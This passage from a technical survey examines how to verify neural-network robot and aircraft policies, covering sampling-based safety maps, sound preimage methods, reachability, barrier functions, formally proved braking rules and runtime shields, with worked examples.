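4. Stop when the queue is empty or when the remaining boxes have reached the smallest permitted size, with sides of length ε. These boxes stay undecided and do not count as safe.

The procedure resembles branch and bound, but it uses the range between the lowest and highest sample in place of interval bounds, which may be too wide. The sampled range may instead be too narrow, so ε-ProVe sometimes labels a box safe even though it contains a violation.

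The choice of cut strongly affects the number of boxes. On one ACAS Xu network, cutting a randomly chosen input produced more than 22,000 safe boxes and took over four minutes. Choosing the cut that best separated safe samples from violating ones produced 2,462 boxes in 27 seconds and covered about the same area.

Marzari and colleagues also ran ε-ProVe on three navigation policies, each with 22 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and five actions. For one policy, it took about a minute to label 64.7% of the input set safe, using 545 boxes. Random sampling estimated the safe share at 67.6%. The researchers allowed at most 18 successive cuts, so at least four of the 22 inputs keep their full range in every box. The map is therefore coarse, although it covers nearly all of the safe volume.

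### How many samples a box needs

Suppose that more than a share $1-R$ of a box violates the property. Each random input is then safe with a probability below $R$, and all $n$ inputs are safe with a probability below $R^n$. The method therefore labels such a box safe with a probability below $R^n$. To be right with probability $\alpha$, we need

$$1 - R^n = \alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln R}.$$

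The formula goes back to a 1942 result by the statistician S. S. Wilks. It doesn't depend on the shape of the network or the number of inputs. For $R = 0.995$ and $\alpha = 0.999$, it gives 1,379 samples.

That is enough for one box. A map with 60,000 boxes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrong label, could contain about 60 wrong ones. For the claim to hold for all $m$ boxes together with probability $\alpha$, each box needs

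$$n \ge \frac{\ln\left(1 - \alpha^{1/m}\right)}{\ln R}$$

samples, which comes to about 3,573 for 60,000 boxes, or 214 million runs of the network in total. The number per box grows slowly, and ten times as many boxes need only about 460 more samples each. The experiments used 3,500 samples, enough for some 41,600 boxes.

In the ε-ProVe theorem, $m$ is the number of boxes in the finished map. Counting every box the algorithm tests, including those it later splits, is safer because each test could produce a wrong label. Since each split divides a box in two, the algorithm runs at most about twice as many tests as there are final boxes (including undecided ones), and doubling $m$ adds only 138 samples per box.

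### What the label promises

Under the safety half of the theorem, there is a probability of at least $\alpha$ that the property is violated in at most a share $1-R$ of the volume of each "safe" box. At the usual settings, this means at least a 99.9% chance that no "safe" box is unsafe in more than 0.5% of its volume. The 99.9% refers to the random draws that produced the map. Neither figure is the probability that the robot will act safely or fail at a given step.

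An ε-ProVe label is therefore a statistical claim about a box, whereas an UNSAT answer from a sound verifier proves that no input in the box violates the property. Marzari and colleagues ran an exact counter on each of the 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had labeled safe for a network with two inputs. Two boxes contained violations, with shares of 0.031% and 0.049%. Both are far below the permitted 0.5%, so the theorem held. Such errors are expected, because 3,500 samples have about an 18% chance of missing a violating share of 0.049%.

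The other half of the theorem concerns coverage. If the true safe set can be divided into boxes whose sides are all at least $k$ times ε, with $k$ at least 3, the map covers at least a share $((k-2)/k)^d$ of it, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With nine inputs and $k = 10$, this is only 13%. The theorem also requires $R > 1 - \varepsilon^d$. For $R = 0.995$ and nine inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, ε must then be above 0.555, and a box with sides three times as long does not fit into the input space. The theorem would therefore give no coverage guarantee for the TurtleBot at these settings. Coverage was still good in the experiments, with a safe area on average 1.3% below the reference value, but this result is not guaranteed.

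### Half a percent in nine dimensions

The 0.5% of a box that the label allows to be unsafe can be a single solid block spanning about 55% of the range of every input. The volume of a box is the product of its sides, so in nine dimensions a smaller box that spans a fraction $s$ of every side takes up $s^9$ of the volume, and setting $s^9 = 0.005$ gives $s \approx 0.555$. With two inputs the block would span about 7% of each range, and with the 22 inputs of the navigation policies it would span about 79%.

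With 3,573 samples, ε-ProVe would almost certainly detect a block of that size. A block that spans 40% of every range is different. It takes up only 0.026% of the volume, and 3,573 random inputs miss it about 39% of the time. In the TurtleBot's forward-collision box, it could consist of all observations with these readings:

- the front beam between 13.5 and 15.5 cm
- the other six beams between 20 and 52 cm
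- the target anywhere within a sector of 144°, at a scaled distance between 0.2 and 0.52.

The forward-collision box covers situations where an obstacle is directly ahead of a robot in cramped surroundings. A policy could drive into the obstacle in every one of these situations, and the whole box could still be labelled "safe".

Taking more samples helps little. To limit the block to 10% of every range, $1-R$ would have to be one billionth, which would take about 6.9 billion samples for a single box. Splitting the box into smaller ones works better because each must pass its own test, but in nine dimensions the number of boxes soon becomes unmanageable.

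### Volume is not frequency

Marzari and colleagues suggest reading the violation rate as the probability that the network makes an unsafe choice. This is correct if inputs are drawn uniformly at random from the box, but a robot's observations depend on the rooms it moves through and its earlier movements. It may therefore encounter the violating inputs in every narrow passage or not at all.

Suppose the TurtleBot stands in the middle of a straight corridor with a chair leg just ahead, thin enough to block only the centre beam. The width of the corridor and the distance to the leg determine all seven laser readings, so these situations form a two-dimensional surface in a seven-dimensional space, where a surface has zero volume. The policy could fail in every one of them without raising the violation rate. A sound proof for the box covers these situations too, because it holds for every point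 in the box.

A partial remedy is to weight the inputs by how often the robot meets them. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, let the user supply a weight $w(x)$ for each input and replace plain averages over the samples with weighted ones. If the weights are concentrated on a small region, few samples count. The authors measure this with the effective sample size,

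$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w(x)\right)^2}{\sum w(x)^2},$$

and warn that estimates become unreliable when it falls below about 1% of the actual number. The user also has to know the right weights, which depend on the building and change whenever the policy does. Recording whole trips is a more direct way to learn how often a robot fails, and it provides a different kind of evidence.

### Maps made of proofs

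Some methods prove that each region they map as safe is safe. Exact enumeration, which Matoba and Fleuret introduced in 2020, divides the input space into regions where each ReLU unit stays either active or inactive. The network is linear within each region, so linear inequalities describe exactly which inputs are safe. The resulting map has no gaps or errors, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units.

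*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) saves work by using linear bounds. In the toy network, the line from the previous section gives $y \ge -0.1 + 0.5x$ for all $x$ from 0 to 1. The right-hand side is at least zero when $x \ge 0.2$, so this bound proves the interval from 0.2 to 1 safe without any cut. After a cut at 0.5, the second ReLU is inactive throughout the left half, so the bound there becomes exact ($y = -0.1 + x$) and the proved region grows to the full safe interval from 0.1 to 1. Repeated halving with only safe-or-unsafe labels never proved the full interval because it could not place a border inside a piece.

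PREMAP also draws random samples, but only to decide where to cut, to tighten the bounds and to estimate volumes. An unlucky sample can make the map less complete or its reported coverage inaccurate, but it cannot cause the map to label an unsafe input as safe. The user can stop the program at any time and keep a valid map. PREMAP2, an extension by Björklund and colleagues, adds confidence intervals for the volumes. With 2,000 samples, most of these intervals were less than one percent wide.

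Such a region is an *inner approximation* because it lies entirely within the true set. INVPROP (Kotha et al., 2023) computes *outer approximations*, which contain the whole true set and possibly more. An outer approximation of the safe inputs can't serve as a safety map, because it may include violations. But when INVPROP is applied to the forbidden outputs, it encloses all violating inputs, so everything outside the enclosure is proved safe. The same is not true of everything outside ε-ProVe's list of "unsafe" boxes, because that includes undecided boxes, which usually contain violations. A barrier function built on whatever remains after removing the unsafe boxes may therefore treat violating inputs as safe.

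Sampling can also be combined with proof by using ε-ProVe to find candidate boxes quickly and a sound verifier to check each one. An UNSAT result proves that the box is safe, while a SAT result means that it contains an unsafe input and has to be split again. Marzari and colleagues ran the verifier VeriNet on cases in which ε-ProVe had labelled the entire input set safe, and VeriNet confirmed the result. Checking a whole map this way looks practical for a network as small as the TurtleBot's. If each check took one second, 60,000 boxes would take about 17 hours on one machine, and the checks can run in parallel.

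### What the maps cost

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) compared the approaches on the same computer. Each method had to map the inputs on which a network chooses certain actions. The target was to cover 90% of those inputs for the aircraft networks (VCAS) and for Dubins Rejoin, a flight-control task, and 75% for the simulated moon landing. "Wrong" is the share of the map where the network does not choose those actions.

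| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Wrong | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | exact enumeration | 131 | 100% | 0 | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0 | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Moon landing | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0 | 85 s |
| Moon landing | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| Moon landing | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
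| Dubins Rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0 | 656 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Exact enumeration could not handle the control networks, and ε-ProVe had memory problems on Dubins Rejoin. RF-ProVe, the new method in the comparison, trains many small decision trees on 20,000 labelled inputs. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, and RF-ProVe uses fresh samples to test the boxes that appear to contain only correct inputs. Without this test, 3.5% of the moon-landing map was wrong instead of 0.3%.

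RF-ProVe's 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, because its formula gives 1,379 samples per box however many boxes there are. Confidence in the whole set of boxes is therefore lower. If 1,024 candidate boxes were all slightly over the permitted limit, the probability that at least one would pass is about 64%.

The table also probably understates what sound methods can now do. The sampling methods' own developers made the comparison, using the original PREMAP. The 2026 survey of policy verification by Marzari and colleagues repeats their figures, so it offers no independent check. Björklund and colleagues report that PREMAP2 is at least ten times as fast as PREMAP on control tasks. If that held for the Dubins Rejoin task in the table, a sound map would take about as long as RF-ProVe's statistical one. This is a rough guess, because the two papers used different computers and input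 ranges.

PREMAP2 also handles convolutional networks for 32-by-32-pixel images, which the original could not. For these networks, it maps which colour patterns in a patch of at most 6 by 6 pixels leave the network's answer unchanged, with a limit of ten minutes per map. The rest of the image stays fixed, so each map covers variations of a single picture.

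## Does a safe action at every step make a safe journey?

A robot drives towards a wall at 1 m/s. Its brakes slow it by 0.5 m/s every second, so once it brakes it needs $1^2/(2 \times 0.5) = 1$ m to stop. It reads its laser and chooses an action every 0.2 s, so it may travel 0.2 m before it reacts. It may therefore need 1.2 m to stop, but its laser has a range of only 1 m.

If this robot's safety property is "do not collide before the next choice", the robot can hit a wall even if its policy chooses an allowed action whenever one exists. In the worst case, the robot first detects the wall from 0.8 m away. The property allows it to drive on because it will still be 0.6 m from the wall at its next choice. The same holds at 0.6 m and at 0.4 m. At 0.2 m the robot has to brake, and it covers 19 cm in the next 0.2 s, which satisfies the property with 1 cm to spare. It is then still moving at 0.9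 m/s, so no action satisfies the property and the robot hits the wall.

Braking at 0.8 m would only have reduced the impact speed to about 0.45 m/s. The robot was driving too fast for the range of its laser, and a rule about the next 0.2 s cannot express that. At 0.9 m/s, it would have needed 0.99 m to stop and could have avoided the crash.

### Sets that the robot never leaves

To exclude such crashes, a proof has to cover what the robot's actions lead to. Let $F(s, a)$ be the state that follows state $s$ when the robot takes action $a$, and let $o(s)$ be the observation that the policy $f$ receives in state $s$. A set $S$ of collision-free states is *invariant* if

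$$F\big(s,\ f(o(s))\big) \in S \quad \text{for every } s \in S.$$

The condition guarantees that a robot in $S$ is still in $S$ after one step. The condition then applies again at the next step, so the robot stays in $S$ for a journey of any length.

For the robot and the wall, the set of states in which the distance $d$ to the wall exceeds the braking distance $v^2/2b$, where $v$ is the speed and $b$ the braking power, is invariant if the policy drives on only where $d > v^2/2b + 0.2v$ and brakes fully everywhere else. Driving on for 0.2 s uses up $0.2v$ and leaves more than $v^2/2b$. During full braking, $d$ and the braking distance shrink by the same amount, so $d$ stays larger.

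A union of verified input boxes need not have this property. Suppose the TurtleBot's front beam reads 16 cm and all others read at least 20 cm, and a verifier has proved that the policy turns. A right turn shifts the readings one place to the left, so the obstacle now appears 30° left of centre and a new reading enters on the far right. If the new reading is 15 cm, two beams are below 20 cm, and none of the three collision boxes from the TurtleBot study contains this observation. A permitted action has then taken the robot out of the verified input set, and the proof does not cover what the policy does next.

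One can try to repair such a set by removing every state from which the policy's action leads outside the set, and repeating this until no such states remain. The resulting set is invariant, but it may be empty. If the robot in the example never braked, the first round would remove all states within 0.2 m of the wall, the next would remove those within 0.4 m, and later rounds would eventually remove every state in which the robot faces the wall.

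The repair also requires the function $F$, which laser readings alone don't provide. The readings don't even determine whether the robot can stop in time. If a wall is 0.5 m away, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s can stop, since it needs 0.35 m, but a robot moving at 1 m/s can't. The TurtleBot's nine inputs don't include its speed, which is harmless as long as it stands still after each 5 cm step. For a robot that moves continuously, the proof must include the speed. All of the following methods therefore start from a model of how the robot moves.

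### Following the robot for K steps

The most direct method computes where the robot can be after one step, two steps and so on. It begins with a set $R_0$ of starting states and computes sets that satisfy

$$R_{k+1} \supseteq \{F(s, f(o(s))) : s \in R_k\}.$$

If none of the sets $R_0$ to $R_K$ contains a collision, the robot is safe for $K$ steps from every starting state. Researchers call this *closed-loop reachability*. The exact shapes of the sets soon become too complicated to store, so verifiers usually replace them with boxes, which makes the computed sets larger than the true ones.

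The excess can grow quickly. A robot following a lane might correct half of its sideways offset $x$ at each step, so that $x$ becomes $x - 0.5x$. If it starts with an offset between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of the centre after ten steps. Interval arithmetic treats $x$ and the correction as unrelated, so it subtracts a number between −0.5 and 0.5 from a number between −1 and 1 and gets a range from −1.5 to 1.5. This range grows by half at every step and reaches ±58 after ten. If the lane ends at ±2, the proof fails at the second step, even though the robot stays within the lane.

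Cutting the starting range into 100 pieces and following each separately extends the proof from one step to 13. With six state variables instead of one, the same fineness would take $100^6$, or a trillion, pieces. Bounding several steps together as one deep network preserves the link between offset and correction, but the bounds on such a network also loosen with its depth. The twelve-step loop queries on the TurtleBot were of this kind and often ran for hours. Marzari and colleagues report the same problem for a representative 2021 method that encloses the reachable states with linear bounds. They say that its over-estimation grows with the number of steps, and that splitting the sets to counter this limits the size of the systems it can handle.

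### Training a policy so that the proof succeeds

Some policies are also easier to verify than others, and training can take this into account. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) start with a policy from ordinary safe reinforcement learning and a second neural network that models the robot's motion. They divide the starting states into a grid of boxes and compute bounds on where the robot can be one step after starting in each box. Where the bounds touch an unsafe region, they train the policy further. They then repeat the process for two steps, three steps and so on.

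The training penalty depends on the bounds themselves. If an obstacle extends from $a$ to $b$ and the verifier's bounds on the robot's position run from $l$ to $u$, the penalty is

$$\max(u - a,\ 0)\cdot \max(b - l,\ 0),$$

which is zero when the two ranges do not overlap. Gradient descent can lower it by steering the robot away from the obstacle or by changing the policy so that the bounds become tighter. Because a correction for step 30 could spoil step 10, Wu and colleagues keep a store of boxes that came close to a violation at earlier steps and include them in every update. If some starting boxes still resist proof at the end, they train a separate copy of the policy for each group of them. The robot selects a copy once, according to where it starts.

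They compared the result with five standard methods of safe reinforcement learning. The table shows how many steps the verifier proved safe from every starting state.

| Task | State variables | Steps proved | Best other method | Average reward | Best other reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Car among five moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Drone in a vertical plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
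| The same, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Drone in three dimensions, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

Lane following took one policy, the car and the planar drone with moving obstacles took two each, and the planar drone with fixed obstacles took four.

The other methods did not train for tight bounds, so their low numbers reflect loose proofs as well as unsafe behaviour. In lane following, all five stayed safe for an episode of 500 steps from more than 99.9% of sampled starting states. The verifier proved them safe for 80 steps from between 88.5% and 99.8% of their starting region. Extending the proof to the rest of the region reduced the reward by nearly half. For the car, the other methods did behave unsafely, violating a safety limit from 6% to 12% of the starting states.

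Wu and colleagues also ran their policies for 500 steps from ten million sampled starting states and recorded no violations. With 95% confidence, the failure rate for such states is below about three in ten million. This is strong evidence about the simulated system, but only the first 15 to 80 steps are proved. They call this a key limitation and concede that an invariant set would give a clearly stronger guarantee. A proof over $K$ steps would provide such a set if it also showed that the robot is back inside the set of starting states after step $K$, because the proof would then apply again from there.

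The method also uses more knowledge than a mapless robot has. Its policies receive positions, angles and speeds, and the moving obstacles travel between known points at constant speed. The TurtleBot has no map from which to predict its readings after a forward step, so its reachable set would immediately fill most of the input space.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) takes the idea further by training the model of the motion in this way too. The training penalises both prediction error and growth of the reachable sets, and it gradually lengthens the horizon while shrinking the set of starting states. This addresses looseness that comes from the model itself, which Wu and colleagues take as given. A model that is easy to bound is not necessarily closer to the real robot, so the prediction error term is needed to keep the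 model accurate.

For some tasks, proving safety over a fixed number of steps is not enough. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) gives the example of cruise control, which must be safe however long the trip lasts, whereas time-bounded proofs typically cover seconds.

### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* proves invariance without following the robot through time. It assigns a number $h(s)$ to every state, negative wherever the robot touches something, and the safe set consists of the states with $h(s) \ge 0$. If the state changes at the rate $\dot s = g(s, a)$ under action $a$, the condition is that for every state in the safe set there is an available action $a$ with

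$$\nabla h(s) \cdot g(s, a) \ \ge\ -\alpha\, h(s),$$

for some fixed $\alpha > 0$. The left-hand side is the rate at which $h$ changes. Deep inside the set $h$ may fall quickly, near the boundary only slowly, and at the boundary, where $h = 0$, not at all. As long as the robot takes such actions, $h$ stays above its starting value times $e^{-\alpha t}$, which never becomes negative. For a robot that acts in separate steps, the corresponding condition is $h(F(s,a)) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(s)$ with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

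For the robot and the wall, the function $h = d - v^2/2b$ works because full braking keeps it constant. The distance alone, $h = d$, fails at the boundary. When the robot touches the wall at speed $v$, the distance is shrinking at the rate $v$, and no braking can bring this rate to zero at once. With $h = d - v^2/2b$ and $\alpha = 5$ per second, a robot at 1 m/s may hold its speed until the wall is 1.2 m away. At 1.1 m it has to brake with at least half its braking power, and at 1 m with all of it. A smaller $\alpha$ makes it brake earlier and more gently. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, it has to start braking at 2 m.

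A suitable action has to exist at every point of the boundary, which is harder to ensure with several obstacles. The barrier function for an obstacle on the left may require a right turn while the one for an obstacle on the right requires a left turn, so the robot can satisfy either condition but not both. The braking function avoids this conflict because full braking satisfies the conditions for all stationary obstacles. An aircraft has no such action because it has to keep flying.

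To guarantee that the set is invariant under a learned policy, one must also prove that the policy always picks an action that meets the condition, or correct at run time any action that doesn't.

The guarantee then has no time limit, but somebody has to find $h$. Engineers can derive it by hand for simple machines. For others, researchers train a neural network to serve as $h$ and then have to verify that network, which Marzari and colleagues describe as shifting the burden of proof rather than removing it. Teuber and colleagues found in 2024 that, for continuous motion, nobody had verified such learned functions for anything beyond simple linear controllers. A later section examines a barrier function that uses the map of unsafe inputs instead.

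### Working backwards from the collision

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes a suitable function from the model of the motion. Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance to the nearest obstacle, counted as negative inside it. The method looks for the value

$$V(s) = \max_{\text{actions}}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s(t)),$$

the closest approach to an obstacle if the robot does its best from now on. Where $V$ is negative, a collision is unavoidable. All other states have a way out, and together they form the largest set in which the robot can stay safe.

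To find $V$, one starts with $V = \ell$, which looks zero seconds ahead, and extends the horizon $T$ by solving

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial T} = \min\Big\{0,\ \max_a\ \nabla V \cdot g(s,a)\Big\}.$$

The equation lowers $V$ wherever even the best action cannot stop the robot from getting closer. In the wall example, it lowers $V$ from $d$ to $d - v^2/2b$ within $v/b$ seconds and then leaves it unchanged. This final $V$ is the barrier function from above, so that barrier function is the least cautious one possible for this robot.

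A computer usually solves the equation on a grid of states. With 100 values per variable, a grid for distance and speed has 10,000 points. The planar drone, with six variables, would need $10^{12}$ points, and the three-dimensional drone, with twelve, would need $10^{24}$. *BaRC* (2018) avoids this by running the computation on a simplified model with fewer variables. It uses the resulting sets to organise a robot's training, where a coarse approximation does no harm. A coarse set would be useless as a safety proof unless it never counted an unsafe state as safe.

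### A proof about the motion, then a check of the network

Robots differ in speed, braking power and reaction time, and a proof with symbols instead of numbers covers them all at once. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, wrote down a robot's possible control decisions together with the differential equations of its motion, and proved the result safe with KeYmaera, a program that checks logical proofs about such mixed systems. Their robot may brake at any time. It may accelerate at up to $A$ and choose a new curve only if the nearest obstacle is further away than

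$$v\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}A\varepsilon^2 + \frac{(v + A\varepsilon)^2}{2b},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the longest time until its next decision. With $A = 0$ this gives the 1.2 m from the beginning of this section. A robot that may also speed up by 0.5 m/s² needs 1.42 m, because it could be faster when it next has the chance to brake. Under this rule the robot never hits a stationary obstacle, whatever curves it drives and however long it drives. The invariant set in the proof is the familiar one, $d > v^2/2b$.

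The rule leaves the choice among the permitted actions open, so a learned policy can make it. Teuber and colleagues turn this into a proof about the policy in the following way:

1. Prove a rule of this kind safe for the motion model, for unlimited time.
2. Take two formulas from the proof, one describing the invariant set and the other the actions permitted in each state.
3. Ask a network verifier whether the policy ever chooses an action that is not permitted while the state is in the invariant set.

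If the third step returns UNSAT, the guarantee for the rule also holds for the policy. In the general form $f(x) \in Y$ for every $x \in X$, $X$ is the invariant set and $Y$ is the set of permitted actions, which now depends on $x$. The verifier still checks one decision at a time, but the allowed outputs now come from a proof that no permitted action leads out of $X$, rather than from an engineer's judgement about which actions look dangerous.

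Standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but formulas such as $v^2/2b$ are curved. Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight segments, chosen so that the verifier may report false violations but cannot miss real ones. The verifier returns each violation as a region in which the network is linear, and a second solver checks that region against the exact formula. For a car that follows another at constant speed, the procedure took between 47 and 300 seconds, depending on the network and on how closely the segments followed the curves.

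The main test was on a set of networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. There is one network, with 270 ReLUs, for each piece of advice the pilot may have received before. The test checked whether, when the other aircraft is in level flight, following the advice can lead to a near collision that was still avoidable.

| Previous advice | Result | Time | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
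| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none |
| Six kinds of advice to climb or descend at a given rate | unsafe | 3.7–5.5 h each | 5,259–49,428 each |

In one violation, the network told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then reversed its advice and told the pilot to descend. A near collision followed six seconds later. Even the two safe results hold only for level flight. When the other aircraft could climb or descend, a non-exhaustive search found violations for these networks too. The analysis also leaves out moments when the network gives no warning.

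Teuber and colleagues also trained a controller to steer a Zeppelin in gusty wind. It performed very well on average, but verification showed it was unsafe in large parts of the input space because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

The method needs a proved rule for the task, and the policy's inputs must include the quantities in that rule. The TurtleBot's network would be small enough, with 32 ReLUs against 270. But Mitsch and colleagues' rule refers to the nearest point of any obstacle, and seven beams set 30° apart can miss that point.

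In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues study an off-road vehicle that has to reach a given point with a given heading and speed. A state counts as safe if the vehicle can still get there without turning back. They prove that a safe action keeps the vehicle in a safe state, and that every safe state before the target has a safe action available. The second proof corresponds to the requirement that a barrier function have a suitable action at every boundary point. Their first definition of the safe states was too cautious for practical use, so they had to relax it and redo the proofs. Their model also differs considerably from a real vehicle with tyres, because it treats the vehicle as a point that steers instantly on flat ground.

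### People who walk into a robot

No robot can rule out every collision with people, since someone can always run into it while it stands in a corner. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove a weaker property called *passive safety*, under which the robot is at rest if a collision occurs:

$$v \neq 0 \ \rightarrow\ d > 0.$$

Obstacles in this proof may move in any direction and change course at will, as long as they stay below a known speed $V$. This is a much weaker assumption than the fixed paths in Wu and colleagues' tasks. The robot may drive on only if the distance exceeds

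$$v\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}A\varepsilon^2 + \frac{(v + A\varepsilon)^2}{2b} + V\Big(\frac{v + A\varepsilon}{b} + \varepsilon\Big).$$

The last term, which the rule for stationary obstacles lacks, is the distance a person can cover while the robot reacts and brakes. The robot from the example takes up to 2.2 s to stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers 3.1 m in that time, so the required distance rises from 1.2 m to 4.3 m. With a laser range of 1 m, the robot could drive at no more than about 0.22 m/s.

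Mitsch and colleagues also give figures for narrow spaces. A robot with 25 cm of clearance in a doorway, a braking power of 1 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.05 s may pass at 0.61 m/s if nothing else moves, but only at 0.12 m/s if obstacles may approach at 1 m/s. If obstacles can move at 2 m/s and the robot reacts in 0.1 s, the permitted speed is zero, even with twice the braking power. Their list of minimum distances is less reliable, because the values for moving obstacles repeat those for stationary ones. For a robot and an obstacle that both move at 1 m/s, the list gives 0.61 m, but the formula gives 1.70 m.

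Passive safety is easier to prove than freedom from collisions because a robot at rest always satisfies it. The robot can therefore maintain passive safety from any state in the invariant set by braking. For the same reason, the property still holds if the robot stops directly in front of a cyclist who can no longer brake. Mitsch and colleagues define two variants that divide the responsibility for avoiding collisions differently. The distances below are for the robot moving at 1 m/s without accelerating and people moving at up to 1.4 m/s.

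| Property | Required distance | Who may still be hit |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | 1.2 m | anyone who moves |
| Passive safety | 4.3 m | people who run into the stopped robot, including those who cannot stop in time |
| Passive friendly safety | 5.5 m | people who could have stopped but did not |
| Passive orientation safety | 4.3 m for visible obstacles | people who approach from outside the robot's field of view |

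The figure for passive friendly safety is based on people reacting within half a second and slowing down by 2 m/s². The robot stops with enough room left for them to stop too. Passive orientation safety suits a robot like the TurtleBot, whose seven beams cover only the half-circle in front of it. Such a robot must be able to stop within the area it has seen, and under the proof, anyone who approaches from behind is responsible for avoiding a collision. This may be a sensible division on a road with lanes, but a toddler behind a robot in a living room is unlikely to know to keep clear.

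All of these properties fail if someone moves faster than $V$. Setting $V$ to the speed of a runner restores the proof, but the robot must then stay so far from people that it may hardly move indoors.

### Arriving

None of these properties rules out endless loops like those of the TurtleBot policies, so arrival needs a separate proof. Mitsch and colleagues show that a robot on a straight line without obstacles can stop inside a target zone if it approaches slowly enough. Its approach speed $V_g$ and the zone's width $w$ must satisfy $V_g\varepsilon + V_g^2/2b < w$. The robot from the example could approach a zone 20 cm wide at up to about 0.35 m/s.

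This result shows only that a suitable sequence of actions exists. To prove that the robot always arrives before a deadline, Mitsch and colleagues have to restrict what it may do, including removing its permission to brake at any time, which had made the safety proofs simple.

No policy can guarantee that a robot moving among people will reach its goal, because somebody may stand in the way indefinitely or step in front of the robot each time it tries another path. Mitsch and colleagues prove that a robot can get across an intersection, but they assume that the crossing obstacle keeps moving at a minimum speed and never turns back, which isn't true of people who stop in a doorway to talk.

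## What does the robot do where the policy has not been verified?

Verification finds faults in a policy but doesn't repair them. Of the 780 TurtleBot policies, 752 drive the robot at an obstacle on at least one observation, so an engineer who wants to use one of them needs a plan for the inputs where it hasn't been proved safe. The robot can correct the policy's action, hand over to a simpler controller or stop. The engineer can also retrain the policy on its failures. The right choice depends partly on why the proof is missing.

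### Unsafe, undecided and unexamined inputs

In an *unsafe* region, the verifier has found an observation on which the policy takes a forbidden action. More computing time cannot change this result. Either the robot takes a different action in that region, or the engineer retrains the policy, starting from the counterexample.

A region is *undecided* when the verifier ran out of time or reached the smallest permitted box size. The policy may be faultless there, and a longer run may show whether it is. Until then, checking the policy while driving is much easier than proving it correct, because a proof has to cover every observation in the box. The robot has only one observation at a time and already computes the policy's action for it, so it only has to compare that action with the rule.

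In an *unexamined* region, there may be no rule to compare the policy's action with. A flat wall 15 cm in front of the TurtleBot's sensor falls outside all three collision properties, so a component that enforced only these properties would let the robot drive into it. The engineer has to add a rule or let another controller take over. Stopping on every unexamined input would not work, because most of the input space lies outside the collision properties and the robot has plenty of room in most of that space.

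Checking a rule such as "do not go forward if the front beam reads less than 18.5 cm" takes a single comparison, so the robot could apply it at every step without a map of safe and unsafe inputs. A map saves time only if the check is slow, for example because it involves many rules or predicts the robot's movement over several steps.

### Three ways to correct an action

A *shield* is a component between the policy and the motors that checks each action and changes any that break a rule. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) found 47 studies that combine reinforcement learning with hard safety guarantees, and sorted them by how they change the action.

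The robot from the previous section is moving at 1 m/s and is 1.1 m from a wall. Its barrier function, with α = 5 per second, requires it to use at least half of its braking power, but the policy's command would keep its speed constant.

- *Replacement* discards the policy's action and substitutes a safe one, either a random choice from the permitted range or a fixed action such as full braking.
- *Projection* picks the safe action closest to the policy's choice, which here is braking at half power.
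- *Masking* restricts the choice beforehand, so that the policy can only select something between half and full braking.

Masking is simple for the TurtleBot's three actions. The robot ignores the score for "forward" and takes the turn with the higher score. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, and there is no obvious one for "forward", "left" and "right".

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor in a vertical plane, using five training algorithms with ten random seeds each. All three methods prevented every violation, while ordinary reinforcement learning kept violating the limits even after it had converged. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least. With projection, small numerical errors left the optimisation problem without a solution, and the system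 tended to end up at the edge of the safe region, where few safe actions remained for the next step. Krasowski and colleagues recommend projection mainly to engineers who already have a suitable formulation, such as a barrier function. Their masking method for continuous actions requires the safe range to be centred within the full range, so it cannot be used in the braking example, where the safe actions all lie at one end.

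Neither task involves obstacles, so this ranking may not hold for navigation. In navigation, a correction can also trap the robot. Suppose an obstacle is 16 cm in front of the TurtleBot and the target is behind the obstacle. The policy selects "forward", but the shield makes the robot turn left instead. The target is now to the right, so the policy turns the robot right, back to where it started. The robot repeats these two turns forever without breaking any rule. Choosing the replacement turn at random would not help if the policy turns back from either side.

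### Verification-guided shielding

Shields that evaluate many rules can be slow. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses a map of the policy's safe inputs to decide when to run the shield.

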